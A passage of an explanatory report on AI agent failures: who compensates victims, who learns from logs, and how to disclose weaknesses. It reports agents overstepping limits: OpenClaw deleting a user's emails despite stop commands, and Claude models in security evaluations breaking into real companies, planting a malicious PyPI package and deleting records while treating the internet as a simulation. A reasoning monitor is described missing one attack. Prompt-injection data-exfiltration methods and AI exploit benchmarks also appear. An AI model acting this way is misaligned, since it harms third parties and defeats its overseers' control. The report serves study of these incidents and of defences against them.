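OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked it to go through her email, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

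Her real inbox was much bigger. A language model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary, a step known as compaction. The summary left out Yue's instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting emails.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 pm she asked what was going on. Over the next three minutes she sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the deletions continued. She had to run to the computer to shut the agent down. By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Yue was using Gmail, which normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably get most of them back.

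About a day after her posts, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognises more ways of telling it to stop. The release notes don't name Yue, but they list "do not do that" as a stop phrase and give "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" as an example. The message must contain only the stop phrase, so "Stop don't do anything" might still fail. The change makes it easier to interrupt an agent that has lost an instruction, but it doesn't make the agent less likely to lose one.

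Yue had paid OpenClaw nothing, so there was no fee to refund. She called the episode a "rookie mistake", according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, and did not publicly blame the software. If someone who works on AI alignment can make that mistake, warning users to be careful probably won't prevent many more like it.

### The trading bot's very large tip

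The same weekend, another OpenClaw agent gave away a fortune on paper. Its builder, the engineer Nik Pash, writing as pashpashpash, tells the story in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He gave the agent, called Lobstar Wilde, a crypto wallet holding $50,000, a Twitter account and permission to trade. Strangers then created a token named after it, assigned the trading fees to its wallet, and gave it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged for money online.

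Then the agent's software crashed. A tool name in the conversation exceeded a 200-character limit, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. Pash had to start a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent picked up the habit of tipping from them, but didn't learn that the wallet already held about 52 million tokens.

Soon afterwards, someone asked for 4 SOL (a cryptocurrency), then worth about $320, for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and checked its balance only after the purchase. It treated the entire balance of 52 million tokens as the amount it had just bought, and sent them all.

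ForkLog estimated the loss at about $250,000 and Pash at about $450,000. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $442,000 and reports that the recipient sold some of the tokens for about $40,000. All three estimates are the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but selling 5% of an obscure token's supply would have pushed that price down.

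Pash hadn't paid for most of the tokens. News of the blunder set off a burst of trading, which brought in more fees from people who traded the token, and by the end of the day the wallet held over $300,000. He had lost a windfall but still had six times what he started with.

OpenClaw had apparently fixed the crash already, but Pash was running an older version. He also found a problem that the fix didn't address. OpenClaw prompts an agent to save important facts to a file before compaction, but not before a crash, so the agent had never written down its balance. Yue's agent lost an instruction and Pash's lost the record of its balance because the only copy of each was in a conversation that the software could discard. OpenClaw reloads certain files at the start of every session, so important instructions are better protected if the user saves them there than if the user only types them into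 the chat.

| Case | Loss | What changed | What the user received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database, later restored, and up to 100 hours of work | Separate databases, easier restores, a planning mode | Promise of a refund |
| OpenClaw inbox, February 2026 | Hundreds of emails trashed or archived, probably recoverable | More phrases that stop the agent | No payment reported |
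| Trading bot, February 2026 | Donated tokens worth $250,000 to $450,000 on paper | A fix for the crash already existed | Nothing from OpenClaw, but large trading fees |

None of these three is a typical user. Lemkin had an audience of software executives, and Replit's chief executive answered him in public. Pash could work out what had happened from the error message, and he points out that someone who doesn't know how an agent's memory works couldn't have done that. The losses also hurt all three less than they might have, because the data came back, the emails were probably in the trash, or the money had been a gift. A person with none of these advantages is less likely to get a fix or a refund, and less likely to appear in any list of cases.

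### How often does anybody pay?

Broader studies cover all kinds of AI incidents, from facial recognition to deepfakes, but few of their cases involve agents. They are still the best available guide to what happens after a failure becomes public.

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a volunteer-run collection that draws mainly on the news. The party responsible for the harm made a public statement, which could be a denial, in 51% of cases. When Tesla was sued over a crash, for example, it released vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault.

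A remedy followed in 25% of cases, but this category covers fines, criminal charges, dismissals and product recalls as well as payments to victims. Fines normally go to the government. Only 65 cases, or 6%, mentioned compensation, and even this count uses a loose definition of AI harm, since it includes DoorDash's $2.5 million settlement over misleading tipping practices.

In the same data, AI companies changed the design of a system in 109 cases and provided compensation in 53, which gives a rough comparison between learning and repayment. They did either in only a small minority of cases.

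These percentages are less exact than they look because a language model did most of the coding. The researchers read all the incidents and used 200 of them to develop ten categories of response. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo each incident's summary and linked articles. The model listed who had done what, decided which categories applied, and supplied evidence for each. To test the model, three people coded a sample of 200 incidents, 20 for each category. They agreed with one another on the type of action 93% of the time. The model matched their answers 87% of the time on actions and 79% of the time on who had taken them.

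An accuracy of 87% is good enough to show that statements are much more common than payments, but it's a weaker basis for estimating how often something as rare as compensation occurs. If the model wrongly labeled 5% of the incidents without compensation as having it, that would produce about 50 false cases, and the total is only 65. It could also have missed real cases. The published accuracy is an average over all ten categories, so the true share of incidents with compensation might well be 3% or 10%.

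Relying on news reports could bias the result in either direction. Reporters rarely hear about a company that quietly refunds a customer, which would make compensation look too rare, but they also rarely hear about a customer who loses $40 and gives up, which would make it look too common. Press coverage may itself push companies to pay, in which case the figure for people whose losses never made the news would be below 6%. Some of the lawsuits were also still running when the researchers collected their data.

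*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) used a different collection, the AI Incident Database, and a much stricter test. The database's editors began tagging company responses in 2023, hoping that developers would explain what had gone wrong. By March 2025, 48 of the database's 962 incidents had at least one report tagged as a response. The paper found that in only five of the 163 tagged reports had a developer or deployer openly acknowledged the incident on its own initiative. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, politicians or the public, or comments that a journalist had obtained from the company.

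This result is consistent with the 51% that Xiao and colleagues found, because a company that tells a reporter "the user was at fault" has made a statement without volunteering an account of the failure. Even the five proper responses promised to learn without explaining what the company had learned or would change. The number is small partly because the editors tagged responses only from 2023 onwards.

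Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that organisations get a more serious response than individuals do. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages in 2016, users got a blog post. When a Microsoft product harmed an organisation, the company opened an official investigation within a month. These are only two incidents, several years apart, so the comparison proves little. They found more consistent evidence that legal pressure matters. In seven of the incidents that drew a response, the company that harmed users had both built and run the system. Legislators held the companies to account in three of these, and the responses in the other four were mostly thin.

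They also found no response from a large AI developer when another business had deployed the developer's language model. Many agents are built this way, with one company's model inside another company's product. A user who complains to the business that sold the agent may be told that the model was at fault, and the model's developer may never have dealt with that user.

### A $650 claim that worked

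In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. A chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He applied in time, but Air Canada refused because it didn't give this discount after a trip.

The airline admitted that the chatbot's answer was misleading and promised to update it, which Xiao and colleagues cite as an example of acknowledging a harm. It also offered Moffatt a C$200 coupon. He declined and took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that handles small claims without requiring a lawyer.

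In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that Air Canada was negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for the difference in fares, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

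He got his money back about 15 months after buying the ticket. A more typical customer might have settled the dispute for a coupon. The ruling doesn't bind other courts or later decisions of the same tribunal, but other companies could learn from it what to expect if they blamed a chatbot for a broken promise.

His claim was easier to make than one over an agent's mistake would be. He had a screenshot of the conversation, and the linked page showed that the chatbot's answer was wrong. The difference between the two fares gave the tribunal a clear measure of his loss. He also had only one company to pursue, because Air Canada ran the chatbot, set the policy and sold the ticket. The camera buyer whose agent paid a fake shop has no such record, and may have to deal with a vendor, a separate model developer and a bank.

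## Which companies end up with the knowledge from agent failures?

The camera buyer's vendor and bank each held part of the record of what went wrong. If the agent ran on another company's language model, that company held part of it too. Its computers received the text of each web page and returned the model's reasoning and next action, which the vendor's software carried out.

### Who can see what

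| Company | Its part of the record | What it can generally do with it | What the user can usually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Text sent to the model, its reasoning and its replies | Check for misuse, and train on it if the vendor agrees | Little, because its customer is the vendor |
| Agent vendor | The request, the pages the agent read, its actions and any errors | Fix and improve the product, within its privacy policy | A task history, perhaps with a summary of the reasoning |
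| Tool provider, such as an email host | What the agent did through the tool | Run and secure the service | Account activity, such as sent emails |
| Bank | The payment and the receiving account | Investigate fraud and report it | A line on a statement |
| Shop | The order and some details of the browser | Process the order and screen for fraud | An order confirmation |

Large developers generally promise business customers not to train models on their data without permission. For people who use a developer's own app, whether their data is used for training depends on their settings. In 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. It extended data storage to five years for those who agreed and kept its 30-day limit for the rest. It could keep conversations for up to two years if its software flagged them as breaking its usage rules. So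 among users who declined, a failed attempt at fraud could stay on record much longer than an honest mistake that cost somebody $400.

Some business customers want the developer to store none of their data. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic introduced a system in September 2026 that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This could help stop an attacker while protecting the customer's secrets, but it would presumably help less when a customer discovers an agent's mistake weeks later.

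In the EU and the UK, people have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month. The camera buyer could use this right to request the log from the vendor, though companies can withhold some material to protect trade secrets. The reasoning trace is probably the hardest part to get, because developers often show users only a summary. OpenClaw users have easier access because much of the log is on their own computers.

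Even a full transcript may not show why an agent failed. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer service agent that looks up a shopper's past orders before giving advice. When the lookup service reaches its request limit, the agent gives generic advice instead. Someone reading the conversation would see only the poor advice and would need the tool's records to find the limit. They therefore want developers and the businesses that deploy agents to keep information about tools as well as activity logs, and to give both to investigators on request. That would help an investigator more directly than the user.

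### Break-ins that the victims hadn't noticed

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems.

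The models were doing "capture the flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve secret information. Anthropic said in its instructions that there was no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other, and the test machines were online.

In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Over four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke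 into one company's application. It stopped after concluding the target was real.

The victims could be harmed whether or not they had adopted an AI agent. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing hadn't detected the intrusions, and might never have learned of them without the developer's logs. Anthropic said it was working with them to repair the damage, but its July post doesn't mention compensation.

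The first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

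Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation in their reasoning. In September, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. To test this, researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also disclosed in September that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked, which it had not mentioned in its July post.

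An outsider couldn't have run those experiments without the transcripts and access to the model. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can study it. In July, it withheld the rest to protect the organisations affected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case, which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported publicly. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own test, and the model took unauthorized actions.

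Anthropic had the record of the January break-in for about seven months before anyone found it. A rival's disclosure prompted the first search, and preparing for an outside review exposed the gap in that search.

### How a logged failure becomes a fix

A developer can turn a failure into a test case by rebuilding the situation and running other models through it. Anthropic built a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after describing their environment as simulated, which it was, so the test can't show what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic also based a test partly on the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI's failure helped improve a competitor's testing.

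Old logs can also show whether a *filter*, software that blocks suspicious actions, would have worked. The filter for Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of Anthropic's three main incidents. A different monitor, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A company that knew what Mythos 5 did but not how it reasoned couldn't have discovered this weakness.

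*Training* is the deepest fix, because it changes the model itself. A developer can add situations like the failure to a model's practice tasks and reward better behaviour. Anthropic found that more practice of this kind reduced biased reasoning on a test kept out of training. Keeping the test separate matters because a model that has practised a test may do well on it without improving elsewhere. Anthropic still couldn't identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

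The vendor of the shopping agent could rebuild the fake shop as a test, or add a filter for suspicious payees. It could do much less about the model, which belongs to another company. If the problem is the model's tendency to explain away warning signs, the model's developer has to hear about it and fix it.

### What developers leave out

Anthropic's public reports don't contain everything its staff know. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intend. They worked from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples Anthropic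 had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public version could therefore have put too much trust in the systems meant to catch failures. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, although METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

Competition is another reason to hold evidence back. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, not agent failures. But a detailed account of a failure can also reveal how a company trains and tests its models, so the same motive could apply.

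Outside reviewers are getting better access. According to *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026), Anthropic has given METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. Anthropic also agreed to let its employees share confidential information for METR's investigation of the break-ins. This access should make it harder for a developer to misjudge its own failures, but competing vendors learn only what METR and Anthropic eventually publish.

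### Do large developers gain the most?

Scale is the main reason to think model developers will end up with this knowledge. If a fault affects one task in 200,000, a startup whose agent handles 100,000 tasks a month would see it about once every two months and might dismiss it as bad luck. A developer whose models handle 100 million tasks a month would see 500 cases in that month. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, cites an estimate that three model providers account for over 80% of deployments.

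Large developers can also learn from criminals who target many different customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". More broadly, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* that established firms may control access to data crucial for AI performance, which would make it harder for new firms to compete.

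But many of those 500 failures may look like successes in the developer's records. The shopping agent reported that it had bought a camera, and the model's output doesn't show that the camera never arrived. Unless the buyer complains and the vendor passes the complaint on, the developer won't know that the transcript it has records a failure.

The alternative view is that public failures let startups sell protection without suffering the losses themselves. Several young security firms have done well this way. In April 2025, the Swiss startup Invariant Labs showed that an attacker could hide instructions in a tool's description, which an agent reads to learn how the tool works. Invariant released a scanner to detect such descriptions, and the security company Snyk bought Invariant in June. Aim Security found that a malicious email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive information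 without the user clicking anything. It published the attack in June 2025, and Cato Networks bought Aim that September.

Lakera, another startup, built a free online game in which players tried to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The players gave Lakera millions of attacks to study, and nobody lost anything. Check Point, a long-established security company, agreed to buy Lakera in September 2025. Most buyers of these startups have been security companies, but OpenAI announced a deal in March 2026 to buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI systems for weaknesses.

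These firms found many of the weaknesses themselves rather than learning about them from other people's losses. That fits the Agent Incident Registry, where vulnerability disclosures almost never involved realized harm. The purchases are weak evidence of how well the products work, since a buyer may mainly want the staff or a way into a growing market. They do suggest that a startup doesn't need millions of customers' logs to learn about attacks, which outsiders can invent and test. It would have a harder time learning about ordinary mistakes, such as an agent ordering the wrong size, because nobody publishes them.

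### A leak that kept coming back

Published lessons can spread slowly between companies. One data leak persisted in other companies' products long after researchers exposed it in one company's product. To cause the leak, an attacker uses prompt injection to make the AI system display an image from the attacker's website and add some of the user's private information to the image's address. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends that information to the attacker.

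The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this problem in several chatbots. Microsoft fixed it in Bing Chat in June 2023, Google fixed it in Bard that October, and OpenAI introduced a partial fix for ChatGPT in December. Two years after Microsoft's first fix, Aim's attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot used the same basic trick. Microsoft had added defences by then, but Aim wrote the image link in a form the filter didn't recognise and sent the data through a Microsoft service that Copilot trusted. Microsoft fixed this too and said no customers had been affected.

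Microsoft knew the lesson, but each new product gave attackers another chance to get around it. Copied fixes are harder to trace because vendors rarely credit a rival. Some good fixes also aren't new. Programmers were keeping test and live databases separate long before Replit did so automatically.

### What insurers learn from claims

A log shows what an agent did, but usually not what its mistakes cost. Insurers can find out because businesses have to document their losses when they make claims. Insurers could then compare the cost of different failures and charge careless customers more.

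Insurers so far have little data on agent failures to compare. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI agents, and colleagues report that most of the risk falls under "silent coverage", where existing cyber, professional liability and general liability policies neither clearly include AI nor exclude it. An insurer that pays for a deleted database under a cyber policy may never record that an agent deleted it. In one survey, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported having mature rules for governing autonomous agents.

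Claims data also go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, tasks would become about 500 times longer over three years, so three-year-old claims would involve very different products. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers also set prices using tests of the customer's agent, and work with model developers to track how customers use AI. Insurers would then depend on the developers for much of their information.

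Some insurers are excluding AI instead. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. An insurer that uses such clauses avoids paying for agent failures but also stops learning what they cost.

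Insurers have good reason to worry about many customers claiming at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $50,000 because of an agent. It can expect about ten claims a year, costing $500,000 in total. But if 300 of the firms use the same model and a faulty update causes that loss at all of them, the insurer owes $15 million. Trout and colleagues recommend that policies exclude losses from failures at model providers for now, which would leave customers without cover when the damage was most widespread.

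They also want insurers to pool their incident data and to ask for a structured investigation report before settling a major claim. In the US, the Closed Claims Project collected insurers' records of malpractice claims involving anaesthesia, and the resulting changes in practice helped to reduce deaths sharply. A similar pool for AI agents would mostly contain the losses of insured businesses. A shopper who loses $400 on a camera probably has no policy that covers it, so the loss wouldn't appear in the data.

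## How much do attackers learn from the same failures?

When someone publishes an account of a failure, other users learn what to update or switch off, but criminals also learn how to attack anyone who hasn't done so yet. The Nomad copycats, for example, could repeat the theft after seeing it once.

This dilemma applies mainly to failures that somebody can cause on purpose. Criminals could do little with the news that Replit's agent deleted a database or that Summer Yue's agent emptied her inbox, so companies can usually describe such accidents in full. A description of a successful prompt injection would be much more useful to them.

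### When does publishing do more good than harm?

Suppose 1,000 small firms use the same email agent, and one gang has found a way to make it leak bank details. While nobody else knows, the gang robs two firms a day. A researcher then discovers the method and publishes it with a fix. Each day, 10% of the firms that are still exposed install the fix. Other criminals need five days to copy the method, and then rob 5% of the exposed firms each day.

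When the copying starts, 590 firms are still exposed. From then on, two firms install the fix for every one the copycats rob, so the copycats rob about 197 of them. The original gang would have needed about 100 days to rob that many by itself. Publishing therefore does more good than harm if the method would otherwise have stayed secret for more than about 100 days.

| Exposed firms that install the fix each day | Copying starts after | Firms the copycats rob | Time the gang alone would need to rob as many |
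|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 days | 197 | About 100 days |
| 10% | 1 day | 300 | 150 days |
| 20% | 5 days | 66 | 33 days |
| None, because no fix exists | 5 days | Eventually all 1,000 | 500 days |

The case for publishing also depends on how easily other criminals could find the method themselves, because secrecy won't protect anyone for long if they can find it easily. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which models a game between software vendors, their users and a hacker, concludes that disclosure can be the best policy only when hackers can easily search for new flaws.

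### What happened after earlier disclosures

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, computers with no legitimate users that researchers put online to attract attackers. They tracked 328 software flaws over nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003, and compared how attacks changed for published flaws and for flaws that were still secret.

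Publishing a flaw added an average of 0.74 attacks per computer per day. Releasing a patch (an update that fixes the flaw) after the flaw was public reduced attacks by 0.48. But nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of the eight comparisons between periods, and the effect in the other five averages about zero. The result for patches is also fragile, because in a regression that allowed for fixed differences between flaws, patched flaws attracted slightly more attacks than published flaws without a patch.

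A patch can help attackers by revealing the flaw it fixes. In the honeypot data, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when there was a patch, compared with 40 days when there wasn't.

Keeping flaws secret hadn't kept users safe either. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files downloaded before the flaws they exploited were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited for an average of 312 days before disclosure. But attacks using 15 of the 18 had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers by then, so attackers seem to have used most of these flaws sparingly while they were secret.

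The number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after the flaws were disclosed. Some of that increase may come from a change in measurement, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. They also couldn't observe what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. Some attacks might have spread anyway, and their spread could have led to the disclosure.

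Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) come closer to a fair comparison in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, which compares flaws announced to everyone at once with flaws first reported privately to the vendor or to security firms. Their data covered 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

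Their explanation is that publication made firms protect themselves faster, so attackers gave up earlier. That is plausible, though the alerts recorded attempted attacks, not successful ones. Who gets hurt can also change even if the total stays the same. A bank with a security team can respond on the day of an announcement, while a small firm without one may just face the attacks earlier. Mitra and Ransbotham warn that poorer and less sophisticated people may bear more of the cost of disclosure.

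### How fast can attackers copy now?

All three studies use data from before 2013, and attackers have since become much faster. The security firm VulnCheck looked at 432 flaws that it first recorded as exploited in the first half of 2025. Attackers had used 32% of them on or before the day of publication, compared with 24% in 2024. Those attackers learned nothing from the announcement, so delaying it would only have left users uninformed for longer. VulnCheck's figures leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody exploited.

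AI models can now do much of the work of turning a known flaw into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on 898 flaws that developers had already fixed. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, received a description of each flaw and had two hours to build a working attack. It built one that used the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, did so in 15. In a separate test, the models received the patches for 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview took full control of that software in 21 cases.

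The two-hour test was run with some security defences switched off, and a real attacker would also have to find victims who hadn't updated. Still, if a model can produce a working attack in an afternoon, a user who installs updates once a month takes a bigger risk than in 2003.

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to 12 months. By October, experts were blaming powerful new models for an increase in attacks, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026), which describes hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

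### Old crypto thefts as practice material

Past thefts from smart contracts can become practice for future attacks. The online collection DefiHackLabs contains scripts that reproduce hundreds of real thefts. In a project Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues used it to build a test from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Each AI model worked on a private copy of the blockchain and had an hour to find the flaw and take the money. Together, ten models succeeded on 207 of the contracts and took a simulated $550 million.

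Some models might have read about these thefts during training, so the researchers also tested models on 34 contracts that thieves robbed after the models' training data ended. The three best models succeeded on 19 of them, or 56%, and took up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, AI agents could exploit only 2% of these contracts. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money, so the success rate is a better guide to the models' skill than the dollar total.

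The researchers then tried two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 altogether. One of them, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, which left a profit of $218. An attacker could probably have done better by first filtering out unpromising contracts.

Both discoveries also show how hard it can be to warn the right person. The developers of one contract didn't reply, but an anonymous rescuer moved the money to safety and returned it to its owners. The researchers found no way to contact the developer of the other contract. Four days after the AI agent discovered that flaw, a real attacker found it independently and took about $1,000.

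Cheng and colleagues updated the test in May 2026 with 12 thefts reported since the start of the year. Mythos Preview reproduced all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The sample is small and the models had eight attempts at each contract, but after a perfect score, this set can no longer measure how much better newer models are.

Fixing flaws in smart contracts may be harder for AI than exploiting them. In February, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, a test built from flaws that auditors had found in smart contracts. The best model exploited 72% of the flaws and fixed 41.5%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models attempted to exploit only a selected subset of the flaws. In *Re-Evaluating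 EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) also criticise the test for running most models only with their own vendor's software and for relying on data from audit contests.

Anthropic published its collection of past thefts even though criminals could use it to improve their tools. Xiao, Killian and colleagues argue that attackers already have strong financial reasons to build such tools, while developers can use the collection to check contracts before launch. The argument is good here because the scripts were already public, but it would be weaker for publishing a new attack that few criminals could have discovered.

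### Why agents are harder to protect

Many AI agents run on the vendor's computers, so the vendor can update every customer's agent at once. This isn't possible for agents that people install themselves, such as OpenClaw. Nik Pash's trading bot crashed because of a problem that a newer version had apparently fixed.

David C warned that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. A vendor can block one version of an attack, but an attacker may get through by rewording it. Requiring approval for payments would limit the damage, but many users won't want to give up the convenience.

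Nobody knows how often the same planted text works on several vendors' agents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, lists whether weaknesses in one agent generalise to others as an open research question. If they often do, a report about one vendor's agent could expose customers of other vendors that haven't started on a fix.

Users may also be unable to tell that they are exposed. Users of ordinary software can usually check its version number against a public list of flaws. But an agent chooses its tools and data while it works, so a weakness may appear only in a particular combination. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a system can be vulnerable even when every component works as intended. A warning that names only the model would alarm many people whose agents are safe, and might not help others who don't know which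 model their agent uses.

For now, criminals may not need these methods. Pustozerova and colleagues cite research showing that attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper, more reliable techniques, such as phishing and stolen passwords, to sophisticated attacks on AI models. So publishing a complicated attack on an agent might help few criminals today. A simple planted message that gets an agent to send money is more worrying because it's as cheap as phishing.

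### Who should hear about a weakness first?

The most common compromise is to tell the vendor privately and publish later. In the email agent example, suppose the researcher gives the vendor ten days, and in that time the vendor automatically installs the fix for 90% of the firms. The original gang robs about 20 firms during the delay, and copycats rob about 20 more after publication, compared with roughly 200 robbed in total if the researcher publishes immediately. But if the vendor takes 100 days, the gang alone robs about 200 firms, so the delay doesn't reduce the losses.

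A private report therefore needs a deadline. The deadline also gives vendors a reason to hurry, since they tend to prioritize flaws that are about to become public. The right deadline is getting shorter as AI makes it easier for someone else to find the same flaw. If no complete fix is possible, the vendor should use the time before the deadline to restrict what the agent can do, then tell users about the remaining risk.

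A researcher can also share the full method with a vetted group, such as other vendors, security firms and large customers. This would let a rival vendor test its own agent before criminals do. But Mitra and Ransbotham warn that it is hard to decide who belongs in such a group and to keep a secret once anyone has heard it. The small firms that adopt agents early are unlikely to be members, so they would benefit only if their vendor belonged and acted on what it learned.

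These firms could still use a public warning that leaves out the method. For the fake camera shop, the warning might read, "Scam shops are getting agents to pay private individuals for branded goods. Require approval for new payees." Users can follow this advice without knowing what on the page persuaded the agent, and criminals learn little from it that scammers didn't already know.

Pustozerova and colleagues suggest something similar for reports of attacks on agents. Public reports would use broad categories instead of a narrative, while investigators and courts could see more detail. Each category should contain enough cases that nobody can identify a victim from it. But reports this broad could become as uninformative as a breach notice that mentions only a "security incident". To be useful, a report should at least include which products are affected, what the agent was able to do,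 and which permission or setting would have prevented the harm.

Leaving out the attack method will protect people only temporarily, because attackers can study the fix or discover the weakness themselves. It also makes the vendor's account harder to check. Publishing the method once most users are protected would let outside researchers test whether the fix works. This matters for agents because a small change to an attack may get around the fix.

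## Who pays today when an agent loses a customer's money?

Someone who has lost $400 to a fake camera shop will probably ask their bank for a refund first. Evotek's *When AI Shopping Bots Go Rogue* summarises a white paper in which the Consumer Bankers Association, a US trade group, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine predict that customers will turn to their bank even when the agent made the mistake. Whether the bank refunds the money depends on how it left the account and who legally counts as the sender.

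### When is a transfer "unauthorized"?

Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US consumers' accounts, limits what a customer can lose, but only on unauthorized transfers. A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer sent it without actual authority and the customer got no benefit from it. But if the customer gave the sender a card and PIN or a login, the sender's transfers don't count as unauthorized until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

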